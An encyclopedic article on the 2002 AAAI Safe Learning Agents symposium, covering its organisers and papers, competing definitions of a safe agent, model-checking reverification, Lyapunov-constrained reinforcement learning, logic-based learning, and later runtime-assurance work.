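# The 2002 AAAI Spring Symposium on Safe Learning Agents

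## What was the Safe Learning Agents symposium, and who was behind it?

Safe Learning Agents was a research meeting held at Stanford University in California from 25 to 27 March 2002. It addressed a practical worry about artificial intelligence (AI). A program or robot that learns will not keep behaving exactly as it did when its makers tested it, so people who depend on it need some reason to trust what it does next. The American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scholarly society, ran the meeting as one of nine symposia that spring and published ten papers from it as technical report SS-02-07.

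In this field, an agent is a program or robot that perceives its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of goals. One system described at the symposium helped a research group with its daily activities, and had to choose when to act alone and when to let a person decide. A learning agent is one whose behaviour changes with experience. Some of the 2002 authors used "adaptive agent" to mean the same thing.

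Reinforcement learning is one common way to build a learning agent, which finds out by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the reward, which its designers intend to be high when things go well. It gradually adjusts its policy, the rule that assigns an action to each state, to raise the total reward it can expect. Later rewards usually count for less, so a run of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, … is worth r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is between 0 and 1. This method raises safety problems because the agent must sometimes try an action whose result it does not know, and the result may be a crash. Testing is also less useful, because the policy changes after engineers check it and may be different a month after release. Some other learning agents use examples to learn explicit rules that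 a person can at least read.

### The event and its organisers

AAAI had about 6,400 members worldwide in August 2001, according to the council minutes in its periodical, AI Magazine (2002). Alongside its national conference, it ran a spring and a fall series of symposia, each a separate meeting on a single topic that researchers had proposed. For the 2003 spring series, AAAI planned to choose about eight topics, and its symposium chair, Holly Yanco of the University of Massachusetts at Lowell, was to review all the proposals. AAAI presumably chose the 2002 symposia in much the same way.

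The symposium's papers are collected in a technical report, SS-02-07. Such reports are a lighter form of publication than a journal, and much of this one is early work. David Musliner's contribution on time-critical systems is an extended abstract, and the one on software design diagrams announces a demonstration. Bryson and Hauser (2002), in *What Monkeys See and Don't Do*, set out a research programme on primate learning and sketch the models they hoped to build. The volume includes some results, but a good part of it consists of proposals.

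AAAI lists the other eight symposia as covering language and knowledge for information access, interactive entertainment, collaborative learning agents, diagnosis and prediction, distributed and embedded systems, logic-based program synthesis, question answering from texts, and the understanding of sketches. Safe Learning Agents was the only one of the nine with safety in its title. The closest to it in subject was Collaborative Learning Agents, which ran on the same three days. In their description for AAAI, the organisers of that symposium focused on performance, asking how to get many agents to serve a goal fixed in advance, such as moving data packets quickly or winning a game of soccer, without central control and with little tuning by hand. The people at Safe Learning Agents asked what could go wrong once such agents had adapted.

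Mike Barley and Hans Guesgen almost certainly organised the symposium. The main evidence is *2002 AAAI Spring Symposium Series*, the joint report on all nine symposia by Karlgren, Kanerva and colleagues (2002). Its eighteen authors are listed in the order of the symposia rather than alphabetically. The first three are Jussi Karlgren, Pentti Kanerva and Björn Gambäck, whom AAAI names as the chair and cochairs of the first symposium. Barley and Guesgen appear in the position corresponding to the eighth, Safe Learning Agents. The University of Bath's record of the paper by Bryson and Hauser supports this, as it lists Barley and Guesgen as editors.

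Barley wrote a doctoral thesis at Rutgers University in 1996 on refining search heuristics, the rules of thumb a program uses to narrow a search. That background fits a concern with how learning new rules affects a problem-solving program. There is much less information about the meeting itself. Karlgren and colleagues covered nine symposia in five pages, which left hardly any room to say who came or what they disagreed about.

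Diana Gordon, who later published as Diana Gordon-Spears and then as Diana Spears, did not co-write the joint report, and the Bath record does not list her as an editor. No paper credited to her in SS-02-07 has been found either, although by 2002 she had been working on the symposium's central question for several years. Her 1998 conference paper, *Well-Behaved Borgs, Bolos and Berserkers*, and her long 2000 article, *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, both concern ways to check an agent again after it has learned.

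Her own writing supports this. Gordon-Spears co-edited the proceedings of the 2002 workshop on Formal Approaches to Agent-Based Systems, published in 2003, and contributed a chapter on Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics. The chapter starts from commercial and military decision-makers' distrust of fully autonomous agents, and from researchers' responsibility for what they release into society. Its bibliography lists four contributions to the Safe Learning Agents symposium, none of them hers, and several of her own earlier papers. She read the symposium's work early and attentively and had helped lay the groundwork for it, but that does not mean she ran it.

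### The ten papers and an invited talk

The contents page of AAAI's *Safe Learning Agents* lists ten titles but no authors. The table keeps that order and adds authors' names where other bibliographies list them.

| Paper | Subject |
|---|---|
| Perkins and Barto, *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning Control* | Restricting a learner's actions so that guarantees hold |
| *Safe Adaptation in an Automotive Vehicle: The Driver Advocate* | Adaptation in a system for car drivers |
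| *Automatic Safe Learning of UML Agents* | Extending an agent's design diagrams under a fixed safety policy |
| Shapiro and Shachter, *User-Agent Value Alignment* | Delegating to an agent whose values differ from the user's |
| Bryson and Hauser, *What Monkeys See and Don't Do* | How primates add new behaviour to reliable habits |
| *Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* | When an agent should pass a decision to a person |
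| *Safe Learning Agents? Logic-Based Agents!* | The case for learning methods based on logic |
| *Are Inductive Learning Algorithms Safe in a Continuous Learning Environment?* | Whether a planning program can still solve old problems after learning |
| *Social Pathologies of Adaptive Agents* | Local improvements that do not help the whole system |
| Musliner, *Safe Learning in Mission-Critical Domains* | The timing of learning and of learned behaviour |

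The symposium also had at least one invited talk, Steve Chien's *Learning Space Exploration Agents: Opportunities and Challenges* (2002). The topic makes sense because a spacecraft is often too far away for its controllers to step in quickly. That makes a strong case for letting it adapt by itself, but a mistake may end the whole mission. The technical report contains no paper with the talk's title.

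The bibliography in Gordon-Spears's chapter lists a paper by Barley and Guesgen, "Towards safe learning agents", as part of the symposium's proceedings, but none of the ten papers AAAI lists has that title. It may have been an introduction by the organisers that was left off the contents page, or it may be the paper on inductive learning algorithms under an earlier title. That paper starts with a general definition of a safe agent, much as an organiser's statement might, and then tests a planning program that learns rules to guide its search, which is close to the subject of Barley's thesis. The second explanation is more likely, though the match rests only on subject matter. The bibliography is also a little careless about the symposium, since it omits the title of the Perkins and Barto paper.

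### What the participants meant by "safe"

The authors did not share a definition of a safe agent. The paper on inductive learning algorithms defines it as one whose future behaviour is predictable, so that people can rely on their own mental model of it. If the agent learns, its user must be able to predict how the learning will affect what it does. The paper derives a more specific requirement from this, because most people expect an agent to still solve, after learning, every problem it could solve before. An agent that becomes much better on average but fails at a few old tasks would break that expectation. The paper arguing for logic-based agents similarly holds that people should be able to predict and analyse learned behaviour, and concludes that reinforcement learning is a poor candidate for safe systems.

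A looser standard in the volume counts a system as safe if people are no worse off with it than without it. For example, an in-car assistant that learns a driver's habits could change in ways nobody foresaw and still meet this standard, provided the driver has no more accidents than before. It could also be perfectly predictable but fail because it distracts the driver, so a system can meet either of the two standards without meeting the other.

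Neither of them covers the problem that the paper on social pathologies describes, in which two or more agents interact so that improvements in local performance don't improve the system. For example, if every car on a road learns the same shortcut, the shortcut jams and nobody arrives sooner, even though each agent has learned something true and useful and would pass a test on its own. Safety in this sense is a property of the group, so inspecting a single agent can't establish it.

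Much of the disagreement is about whether to measure an agent against its earlier self, a world without it, or the needs of the whole system. Other contributors instead asked whether the agent stays within fixed limits. The work on design diagrams checks each change against a written safety policy, and Perkins and Barto build the limits into the set of actions from which the agent may choose. Bryson and Hauser wanted an agent to adapt only within safe territory. These definitions are the most exact and the closest to Gordon's earlier work, but somebody has to write down the right limits beforehand. Shapiro and Shachter started from that difficulty, since the user and the agent may have different values and may not even describe the problem in the same terms. Musliner added that a definition must include time, because correct behaviour that an agent learns or carries out too late can be as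 bad as an error.

### The workshops that followed

Barley continued to work on the subject, although the word "learning" soon dropped out of the title. The second international conference on autonomous agents and multiagent systems (AAMAS) met in Melbourne from 14 to 18 July 2003, according to dblp's *AAMAS 2003*. AAMAS advertised a workshop called "Safe agents", with Barley as the contact. Another workshop on the same list was about the risks of computational autonomy, and a third was about autonomy, delegation and control, so by then others were raising such questions too.

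A regular series, Safety and Security in Multiagent Systems (SASEMAS), ran from 2004 to 2006. It began at the 2004 AAMAS conference in New York, and some of the papers there were very practical. Kroll-Peters (2004), in *Applying Security Standards to Multi Agent Systems*, described getting a framework for building agents certified under the Common Criteria, a standard for evaluating computer security.

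The series ended with a book, Barley, Mouratidis and colleagues (2009), *Safety and Security in Multiagent Systems*, which contains 22 papers. Gordon-Spears was one of its six editors, which is the clearest working connection between her and Barley. (The University of Auckland's entry for the book already lists her as Spears.) Guesgen was not an editor. The book returns to several themes from 2002, with chapters on adjustable autonomy and on preventing and handling anomalies in an autonomous spacecraft experiment. One chapter is called "The First Law of Robotics", the title of a 1994 paper in which Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni asked how an agent could avoid doing harm. No chapter title contains the word "learning", and most of the book is about coordination, planning and protection against attack.

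The meaning of "safe" also changed. The book's description, which AbeBooks reproduces, defines security as a system's ability to deal with threats that other intelligent agents or systems cause on purpose, and safety as its ability to deal with "any other threats to its goals". This ties safety to the system's goals, whereas the 2002 definition of predictability was about what users could rely on. Read literally, the book's definition would count a system as safe if it reached its goals but hurt bystanders on the way. The editors can hardly have intended that, since the same description opens with the danger of injury to people. The description also keeps part of the original question, since it mentions that agents may have to learn for themselves which parts of their surroundings are dangerous.

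General histories and surveys of AI safety do not seem to cover the symposium as an event. It appears mostly in citations of individual papers, and even these can get its details wrong. Gordon-Spears called it a workshop, and the Bath record for Bryson and Hauser's paper gives the symposium's start date as 1 March, more than three weeks too early.

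## How can an agent be checked again after it has learned?

A proof about an agent's behaviour may no longer hold once the agent learns something. Repeating the proof after every change, called reverification, would address this, but proofs are slow and an agent in the field may need to act on what it has learned within seconds. Gordon's 2000 article, *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, is mainly about this delay. She wanted agents that could adapt, stay predictable and respond quickly, so she looked for cases where an agent could shorten the second proof or skip it.

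Gordon's method of proof is model checking, a form of formal verification. A program searches every state that a model of the system can reach, and either confirms that a stated property holds or returns a counterexample, a sequence of actions that violates the property. She mentions a model checker that found an error in a system meant to make buildings more resistant to earthquakes. The error would have made the vibrations worse.

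### Plans, properties and changes

Gordon writes an agent's plan as a finite-state automaton, which is a finite set of states joined by arrows. Each state is a subtask, and each arrow is labeled with the actions that take the agent along it. The automaton fixes which actions the agent may take in each state and where they lead, but not which one it will choose, so a plan permits a set of action sequences. Each sequence is endless because the agent keeps running. A property holds for the plan only if it holds for every permitted sequence.

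Her running example has two rovers and a lander on another planet. One rover collects samples and passes them to the other, which carries them to the lander, and the lander sends data to Earth. She concentrates on two classes of property:

- An Invariance property, written □¬p, means that p never happens. For example, the second rover must never deliver while the lander is transmitting.
- A Response property, written □(p → ◇q), means that whenever the trigger p happens, the response q eventually follows. For example, once the first rover has handed over samples, the lander must at some point receive something.

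Both examples involve more than one agent, so the model checker has to combine their plans into a joint plan, with one state for every combination of the agents' states. Three agents with 45 states each give 45³, or 91,125, joint states, and the number grows exponentially as agents are added. Gordon's model checker confirmed that the properties held for the rovers, but she doubted that most readers could tell this by looking, even though each rover's plan has only two or three states.

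The agents learn by an evolutionary method that makes small changes to a plan and keeps those that work well. A change may add or delete an arrow, add or remove actions on an existing arrow, or move an action from one arrow to another. Before release, the designers verify the initial plan and repair it if necessary. Once in the field, the agent makes one change at a time and reverifies the plan. If the check fails, it tries a different change or uses the counterexample to guide a repair. This cycle continues as long as the agent runs.

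### One safe change and one unsafe change

A single rover with three states is enough to show what can go wrong.

| State | Permitted action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | Collect | Loaded |
| Loaded | Take the short route | At lander |
| Loaded | Take the long route | At lander |
| At lander | Deliver | Empty |

Learning must preserve the property that every "collect" is eventually followed by a "deliver". The property holds at the start because a loaded rover can only drive to the lander, where it can only deliver.

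Suppose rocks block the short route and the rover deletes that action. This removes one path between the trigger and the response, but the rover can still collect, take the long route and deliver. The plan already allowed every sequence that remains, so none of them can break the property.

Now suppose the rover learns to recharge in the sun and adds a "wait" action that leads from the Loaded state back to Loaded. The plan now permits the rover to collect and then wait forever, so reverification fails. In practice the rover might always move on when its battery is full, but the automaton doesn't record why the rover chooses an action, so the checker must consider every permitted sequence. One repair is to make "wait" lead to a new state from which the rover can only drive on.

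### Changes that need no new check

The reasoning about the blocked route applies to any plan and any property of this kind. If L(S) is the set of sequences that plan S permits, and S′ is the plan after a deletion, then L(S′) ⊆ L(S). If every sequence in the larger set satisfies a property, so does every sequence in the smaller one. Gordon calls a change "safe" when a proof like this guarantees in advance that the change will preserve the property. Her results for a single plan follow.

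| Change | Invariance | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Delete an arrow, or remove actions from it | Always preserved | Always preserved |
| Move an action to another existing arrow from the same state | Always preserved | May fail |
| Move an action to an arrow that returns to the same state | Always preserved | May fail |
| Move an action to a new arrow leading to a different state | May fail | May fail |
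| Add an arrow, or add actions to an existing one | May fail | May fail |

The second and third kinds of change preserve Invariance because they don't let the agent reach any new state or take any new action. But they can break a Response property by creating a loop in which the agent puts off the response forever.

Deletion can also make a plan useless. If the rover deleted both routes, it would be stuck in the Loaded state and the plan would permit no endless sequence. The property would then hold only because no sequence was left to break it, and the samples would never reach the lander. Gordon recognised that an agent must also check for this problem, and was still developing a quick way to do so.

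When several agents each learn on their own plan, only the changes in the first row of the table remain safe without a check. An action added to an existing arrow in one agent's plan can create a new arrow in the joint plan, and so let the group reach states it could not reach before.

### Re-checking only what changed

For the remaining changes, Gordon wrote incremental algorithms, which reuse the earlier verification. When one agent changes what a single action does in a single state, the algorithms update only the entries of the joint plan that involve that state and action. They start the search from the changed states instead of from the beginning, and ignore changed states that the agents could not reach before. A change affects only what can happen after it, so this search finds every new violation of properties about what happens later.

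Her quickest tests apply when a learner adds an action to an existing arrow in a single plan. For an Invariance property, the program only has to check whether the new action is forbidden. For a Response property, it rejects the new action if it is a trigger, or if the actions already on the arrow count as responses and the new one doesn't. This test never approves a harmful change, but it rejects some harmless ones because it doesn't check the rest of the plan.

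Gordon tested the algorithms on randomly generated plans for three agents, with 25 or 45 states per agent and 12 joint actions. She used five properties of each class and ran six trials per property, so each average covers 30 runs. The algorithms in each comparison received the same plans and random changes. These are the average processor times for the 45-state plans on a Sun Ultra 10 workstation.

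| Task after a change | From scratch (seconds) | Incremental (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Invariance: rebuild the joint plan | 0.193 | 0.0006 |
| Invariance: search it | 0.212 | 0.0005 |
| Response: rebuild the joint plan | 0.587 | 0.0018 |
| Response: search it | 0.183 | 0.091 |
| Response: full check after adding an action to an existing arrow | 2,871 | 0.000006 |

The first four rows are for a random change to one agent's plan. The savings are large except in the search for Response violations, which took about half as long as before. None of these changes happened to break a property, so this part of the experiment measured speed but not whether the algorithms catch errors.

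The last row is the source of Gordon's headline result, a speedup of about half a billion times. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the full check found an average of 12,553 violations per run, and the extra searches they caused took up much of its 48 minutes. On plans without violations, the same search took less than a fifth of a second. The quick test returned only a yes or a no, and for plans of this size half of its answers were false alarms. Gordon replied that an agent could try a long series of changes in less time than one full check would take. That is a fair defence if harmless alternatives are easy to find, but the test also stops the agent from learning any new action that counts as a trigger.

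### What the method leaves out

The rover plans were simplified illustrations. Gordon built a working version of the rovers and another program that evolved a strategy for a board game, but she reported no use in the field. Her method assumes that someone has already written down the right properties. It can't handle plans that involve probabilities, and she left repairing failed plans and checking several changes at once for future work.

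A proof about a plan is also only as reliable as the plan's description of the world. If a rover takes the action "deliver" but drops its samples beside the lander, the automaton still records a delivery.

Time limits are another gap, because a Response property requires only that the response come eventually. A delivery after ten years would satisfy it. Musliner argued at the symposium that most research ignored the timing of both learned behaviour and the learning itself. An aircraft that loses its engines, for example, needs an adequate plan before it loses too much height, and can't wait for its software to work out a perfect one. Gordon had dealt with part of this problem by making reverification faster, but she could not prove that a learned action would meet a deadline.

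In a later paper, *Deadline-Safe Reach-Avoid Control Synthesis for Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Lu and colleagues use reinforcement learning to look for a controller that reaches its target by a deadline while avoiding unsafe states. Two of those colleagues, Oleg Sokolsky and Insup Lee, had written a paper with Gordon in 1999 on monitoring and steering mobile agents.

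### Two other approaches at the symposium

Engineers at Motorola planned for cases where part of the proof fails. *Safe Adaptation in an Automotive Vehicle*, by Miller, Massey and Gardner, describes the Driver Advocate, a system that would watch a driver's attention and decide when and how to present information, but would not drive the car. It would learn, for instance, whether a driver preferred visual or audible warnings and how well that driver handled sharp turns. It would also adjust when a sensor failed or a mechanic replaced one.

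Each agent in the system would have a formal specification that included constraints on its behaviour. Learning would add or change rules, producing a new specification. The engineers would prove as many of the constraints as they could and have the system monitor the rest while the agent ran. They would keep the old agent running alongside the new one in case the new one responded too late or broke a constraint. Once they had enough confidence in the new agent, they would retire the old one.

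This is more practical than requiring a complete proof, but the assurance is weaker. A monitor may detect a violation only after it has begun, and a good record in ordinary traffic is little evidence of how the agent will handle rare emergencies. Using rules instead of automata also makes proof harder, and Gordon had preferred automata partly because interactions between rules are so difficult to verify.

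Miller and colleagues were only beginning the project and had no results. They did not know how much experience a new agent should have before it is trusted. This question matters most, because the plan to retire the old agent depends on the answer. They also did not know which aspects of the new agent's behaviour to measure when computing power was limited. Finally, they asked how to tell which constraints affect the safety of the driver and others on the road, and whether a system could learn this for itself.

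The paper on UML agents stays closer to Gordon's approach. The Unified Modeling Language (UML) is a family of diagrams for designing software. Schumann and Whittle explain in *Automatic Synthesis of UML Designs from Requirements in an Iterative Process* that designers often start from scenarios, each tracing one run of the software. In the symposium paper, a program turns a set of scenarios into a statechart, a diagram of states and transitions much like Gordon's automata. The program also checks the scenarios against a safety policy written as formal constraints.

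People teach the agent after its release by sending it new scenarios that show the behaviour they want. The agent extends its own statechart with essentially the same algorithm, checking the constraints at every step. Engineers can then read what it has learned directly from the statechart. This is a narrow form of learning, since a person supplies each new behaviour, and it was meant mainly for low-level components such as agents' communication protocols. The method also restricts the safety policy to keep the computation manageable.

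### Learning the constraints themselves

All these methods depend on somebody writing down the right constraints. Gordon, by then publishing as Diana Spears, later worked on learning constraints from an expert's example. *Learning Constraints via Demonstration for Safe Planning* (2007), which she wrote with Kuter, Levine and others, applied the idea to military airspace, where a manager moves blocks of reserved airspace so that they don't overlap.

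Their simplest learner records the lowest and highest values that the expert uses. If an expert sets the minimum altitude of a block at 34,000 feet and later at 25,000, the learner accepts anything between the two. With few examples, this is too strict. In one illustration, the true limits are 25,000 and 40,000 feet, and the expert's first five choices range from 25,278 to 37,321. The learner would forbid 39,000 feet only because the expert had not yet used it.

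A second version therefore uses Bayes' rule to estimate the limits. It starts with a rough belief about where they usually lie and updates it after each choice x:

P(limits | x) = P(x | limits) × P(limits) / P(x)

The user then picks a level of risk, ε, and the learner sets each limit so that, according to its updated belief, the probability that the limit is laxer than the true one is only ε. A smaller ε makes the limits more cautious and leaves the planner less room. The calculation assumes that experts never break the real limits when they first place a block of airspace, so if an expert habitually breaks one, the learned safety rules could allow it.

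*Learning and Verification of Safety Parameters for Airspace Deconfliction* (Rebguns, Green and colleagues, 2009) describes such a learner within GILA, a larger system funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. Three planning agents learned from a single expert demonstration, and each proposed parts of a solution. A checker then examined the combined plan, because some conflicts appear only when the parts are put together. Gordon built a joint plan for the same reason. After two years of work, GILA slightly outperformed human trainees.

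Gordon's checker tested whether any permitted sequence could ever break a property. GILA's checker instead examined one proposed plan at a time and accepted it if the number and severity of violations stayed below a threshold. This is probably the most a checker can do when the constraints are themselves estimates.

### Reverification in 2025 and 2026

Many learning agents now use neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a large number of numerical weights. Retraining usually changes many weights at once, and no simple kind of change is certain only to remove behaviour, the way deleting an arrow is. Incremental verifiers for neural networks can reuse parts of an earlier proof when the new network is close to the old one, but they work on networks far smaller than the language models behind today's most capable agents. A property such as "gives no harmful advice" is also much harder to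 state mathematically than a rule that forbids a rover from delivering at the wrong moment.

Engineers who build physical systems often safeguard a learner while it runs instead of proving it safe. In a common design, a program simulates the next short period under the learned controller. If the simulation stays safe, the learned controller continues. Otherwise, a trusted backup takes over. *Runtime Learning Machine* (2025) combines a high-performance "student", which keeps learning on the real machine without full verification, with a high-assurance "teacher" and a coordinator. The pairing resembles the Driver Advocate's old and new agents. Such a design avoids the need for a new proof each time the agent learns, but its safety depends on the quality of the backup and of the model used to predict danger.

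Testing is also limited by the available data. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) found few public data sets for safety-critical systems, and those cover very few applications.

Formal proof can still help when nobody can formally verify the learner's behaviour. The monitors and backup controllers around the learner are often ordinary code that changes only when someone edits it, so engineers can verify that code before release without repeating the proof each time the agent learns.

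## Can the way an agent learns make it safe?

Gordon's agents are checked after they learn. Theodore Perkins and Andrew Barto, of the University of Massachusetts Amherst, wanted to make that check unnecessary by restricting what the agent can do. If every available action is acceptable, the agent's safety doesn't depend on which one it learns to prefer. Another paper argued that safe agents should not be based on reinforcement learning and should instead learn rules in logic, which people can read.

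### A guarantee that ignores what the agent has learned

*Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Perkins and Barto, 2002), a journal article published nine months after the symposium, gives the fullest account of the first approach. The approach relies on a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number L to each state of a system. The number often works like energy. A ball rolling across a flat floor loses energy to friction, so we know it will stop, even if we can't say where. Control engineers had long used such functions to prove that a system with a fixed controller settles down, and Perkins and Barto applied them to a controller that keeps changing.

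They require L to be positive in every state outside the target. Every permitted action must then either take the system into the target or lower L by at least a fixed amount d. Under these conditions the system reaches the target within

k = ⌈L(start) / d⌉

steps, where the brackets mean rounding up. To see why, suppose the system is still outside the target after k steps. L has fallen by at least d each time, so it is now at most L(start) − kd, which is zero or less. But L is positive everywhere outside the target, so the system can't be there.

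For example, if L starts at 10 and d is 0.5, the system arrives within 20 steps. If d is 0.6, 10 divided by d is about 16.7, so the limit is 17 steps. Each step must lower L by at least a fixed amount, because an agent that lowered L by 1, then ½, then ¼ and so on would never get below 8.

The proof does not depend on how the agent chooses its actions. Even if it has learned badly or picks actions at random, it will arrive within 20 steps. Engineers could replace the learning algorithm without repeating the proof. The result also sets a deadline, which Gordon's Response properties could not do. Because L never rises on the way, the agent never enters a state with a higher L than its starting state. If high values of L correspond to danger, this is also a safety limit.

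Random disturbances weaken the guarantee. Suppose that L never exceeds 10, and that each step has at least a 90% chance of lowering it by 0.5, whatever happened before. Twenty successes in a row are enough to reach the target, and the chance of that is at least 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The agent gets another chance every 20 steps, so the probability that it is still outside the target after 1,000 steps is below 0.2%. It will arrive eventually with probability 1, but no longer by a fixed deadline. If the chance per step were only 10%, the theorem would still guarantee eventual arrival, but the chance of 20 successes in a row would be 10⁻²⁰, too small for the guarantee to be useful in practice.

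### Swinging up a pendulum

Perkins and Barto tested the idea on a simulated pendulum with a motor at its pivot. The agent had to swing the pendulum upright as quickly as possible. The motor had less than a quarter of the strength needed to hold the pendulum horizontal, so the agent had to swing it back and forth to build up energy. In their units, the pendulum has an energy of 0 when it hangs still and 2 when it balances upright, so they set L to 2 minus the energy.

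The energy changes at a rate equal to the pendulum's speed of rotation times the motor's torque, so pushing in the direction of motion adds energy. The researchers wrote two controllers that did this, one at full strength and one at half strength. Both eased off near the points where the motor and gravity would cancel out and the pendulum might get stuck. Once a second, the agent chose which controller to use. When the energy reached exactly 2, the motor switched off and the pendulum coasted to the top. This kept the agent from building up excess energy, which might damage a real machine.

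They compared this design with three others that gave the agent more freedom. The first added constant pushes in either direction, which can remove energy. The second offered only the constant pushes. The third dropped the rule about switching off the motor and combined constant pushes with a standard controller for balancing near the top. They ran each design 25 times, with 20,000 learning trials per run, and after every trial they tested the agent with learning and exploration turned off. The table gives the test results.

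| Measure | Energy-raising controllers only | Energy-raising controllers and constant pushes | Constant pushes only | Constant pushes and balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success in first 10 tests | 100% | 96.0% | 82.4% | 50.4% |
| Mean time, first 10 tests (seconds) | 25.4 | 70.7 | 222 | 584 |
| Mean time, last 1,000 tests (seconds) | 21.0 | 19.8 | 19.5 | 18.7 |
| Longest test (seconds) | 35.2 | Over the 900-second limit | Over the 900-second limit | Over the 900-second limit |

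The restricted agent was good from the start and never failed. The agent in the second column had the same two good controllers but still failed some tests, so offering safe actions was not enough. The designers had to remove the other actions. This second agent never failed while it was learning. Exploration is usually dangerous, but here it made the agent more reliable, because acting at random on a tenth of its steps got it out of unproductive cycles.

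The restriction also slowed the agent. By the end of training, it took about 12% longer than the least restricted one. A pendulum gains little energy while it moves slowly, as it must whenever it changes direction. It is faster to push against the motion for a moment, which turns the pendulum round sooner and lets it gain more energy on the next swing. The push briefly raises L, so the restricted agent could never try it.

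A simulated robot arm with three joints gave similar results. Perkins and Barto let four of its five controllers act only while they lowered L fast enough. Otherwise, the trusted fifth controller took over. The restricted agent's average cost, which combined distance from the goal with effort, ended about 13% higher than the unrestricted agent's. But its highest cost in a single test was 2,412, compared with 244,510 for the unrestricted agent. For most machines that work near people, the lower worst case would be worth the higher average.

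In a version of the pendulum task with random disturbances, the theory added very little, because the disturbances alone would eventually bring the pendulum upright whatever the agent did. Well-designed controllers still helped a great deal at first. Over the first ten tests, the pendulum spent an average of 287 of 999 seconds away from upright for an agent with these controllers, compared with 925 for an agent with only simple pushes. By the end, the two agents were almost equal.

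### What the designer must already know

All of these results come from simulations. The method also needs a suitable L before learning begins, and finding one usually requires a good model of how the system moves. Perkins and Barto acknowledged that an engineer with such a model could let the agent learn in simulation, where accidents do no harm. Their method is more useful when the model is only roughly right. They conjectured that it would extend to such cases if the designer could find a single L that works for a whole class of possible systems.

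The method also suits only some tasks, mainly reaching a state, staying near it or following a path. There is no obvious L for giving a customer good advice. The guarantee also covers only what L measures. A robot arm could lower L at every step and still hit someone beside it, because L does not include people's positions.

### The case for learning in logic

The symposium paper in favour of logic-based agents argues against reinforcement learning because it relies on emergence, which makes the learned behaviour hard to predict. Useful behaviour arises from many small numerical adjustments, and none of them is a rule that an engineer could inspect. The paper recommends explanation-based learning and inductive logic programming instead.

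In explanation-based learning, a program solves a problem and then uses what it already knows to prove why the solution worked. Suppose a delivery program saves a trip by putting two parcels on one truck. The proof uses the facts that the parcels had the same destination and the truck had room, but not that the truck was red. The program then turns the facts used in the proof into a general rule.

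Inductive logic programming starts from several examples and some background knowledge. FOIL, a well-known method of this kind, begins with a rule that is too general and adds conditions until the rule no longer covers the wrong cases. It might start with "keep the parcel on the plane" and end with "keep the parcel on the plane if the plane is not in the parcel's destination city". A person can read this rule and see whether it makes sense.

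The results of Perkins and Barto show that the objection to reinforcement learning is too broad. It is hard to predict which controller their agent will choose at a given moment, but the pendulum is certain to reach the top, and engineers can calculate a time limit. Whether that is predictable enough depends on the task. Only the outcome matters for a pendulum, but a nurse working beside a robot would also want to know which way its arm is about to move.

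### A planner that got worse by learning

The symposium paper on inductive learning algorithms raises a problem for the other half of the argument, that learning in logic makes an agent safe. It describes tests of Blackbox, a planning program that had done well in recent competitions. Blackbox turns a planning problem into a large logical formula and searches for a way to satisfy it. Its learning component used FOIL to find search-control rules, which limit the options the planner considers. These rules can save time, but a bad one may exclude the only solution.

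The paper discusses two ways to organise the learning. Under the sandbox protocol, the agent learns in isolation, and its users can test the result before they rely on it. This is the natural way to make sure the agent still solves its old problems, but it doesn't work where an agent must use a lesson almost as soon as it learns it. For those settings, the paper describes an incremental protocol, in which the agent keeps learning while it works and uses what it learns straight away.

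Under the incremental protocol, blackbox solved far fewer problems. Learning had made it lose old abilities, so it failed the paper's test of safety.

A likely reason is that rules learned from a few examples can be too strong. If no truck has to return to a depot in the first ten delivery problems, a learner might conclude that trucks should never return to one. That rule is short, readable and consistent with every example, but a planner that follows it can't solve an eleventh problem in which a truck has to go back for a second load. The bad rule may also persist, because a planner that fails to solve a problem gets no new plan from which to correct it.

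This experiment tested only one planner and one learning method, and it provides little evidence about explanation-based learning, whose rules follow from what the program already knows. Those rules have a different weakness, since checking many of them can take longer than the search they were supposed to shorten. But the experiment does show that readable rules are useful only if somebody reads them in time, and the incremental protocol leaves little time for that. A simple precaution would be to run the planner again without its learned rules whenever it fails. It would then keep its old abilities, though it would sometimes take longer.

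### Why a monkey might refuse to learn

Bryson and Hauser started from the observation that animals learn less freely than one might expect. Pigeons can learn to peck for food but not to avoid a shock, and to flap their wings to avoid a shock but not to get food. Bryson and Hauser suggested that such limits may protect behaviour that already works, since an animal that could learn anything could also learn something disastrous. Some psychologists had assumed that the limits were defects that evolution had not yet removed.

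The main example is a task in which food sits inside a transparent box with one open side, facing left or right. Adult cotton-top tamarins, which are small monkeys, reach straight for the food and repeatedly hit the clear wall. Human infants under about seven months do the same, while adult rhesus macaques find the opening. Tamarins can succeed with the clear box if they first practise with an opaque one. So they can reach round the side, but seeing the food seems to stop them from looking for another way in.

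Bryson and Hauser concluded that learning a skill and learning when to use it are separate problems. They planned to build software agents that reproduced the monkeys' successes and failures and, if possible, each monkey's learning history. The agents would consist of modules, each with its own actions and limited kind of memory, so that a mistake in one would do little damage elsewhere. They expected such agents to miss some useful opportunities, as the monkeys do, and accepted this for the sake of safety.

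None of this had been tried. Bryson and Hauser describe the version in the symposium volume as the summary of a funding proposal, and they warned the organisers that they would probably withdraw the paper if the proposal was not funded. A longer version reports a grant from the US National Science Foundation but no results.

The biological argument is plausible but weak. A tamarin that keeps hitting a clear wall may be showing an evolved safeguard, or it may be bad at suppressing an impulse. In a forest, visible food is rarely behind something hard and transparent, so reaching straight for it is usually right, and there may have been no selection pressure for anything better. To support the safeguard explanation, the researchers would have had to show that agents with such limits do better over a lifetime than similar agents without them.

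### Lyapunov functions that a program learns

Later researchers addressed the main weakness of Perkins and Barto's method, its dependence on knowledge the designer must supply. In 2017 Felix Berkenkamp and colleagues let the agent learn how the system moves. Their agent starts with a controller that is safe in a small region and a statistical model that includes a margin of error. It treats a state as safe only if L would fall even in the worst case within that margin. As the agent collects data, the margin shrinks and the safe region can grow. They used this method to train a neural network to balance a simulated pendulum without ever letting it fall. The guarantee holds only with high probability, and only if the assumptions behind the statistical model are correct.

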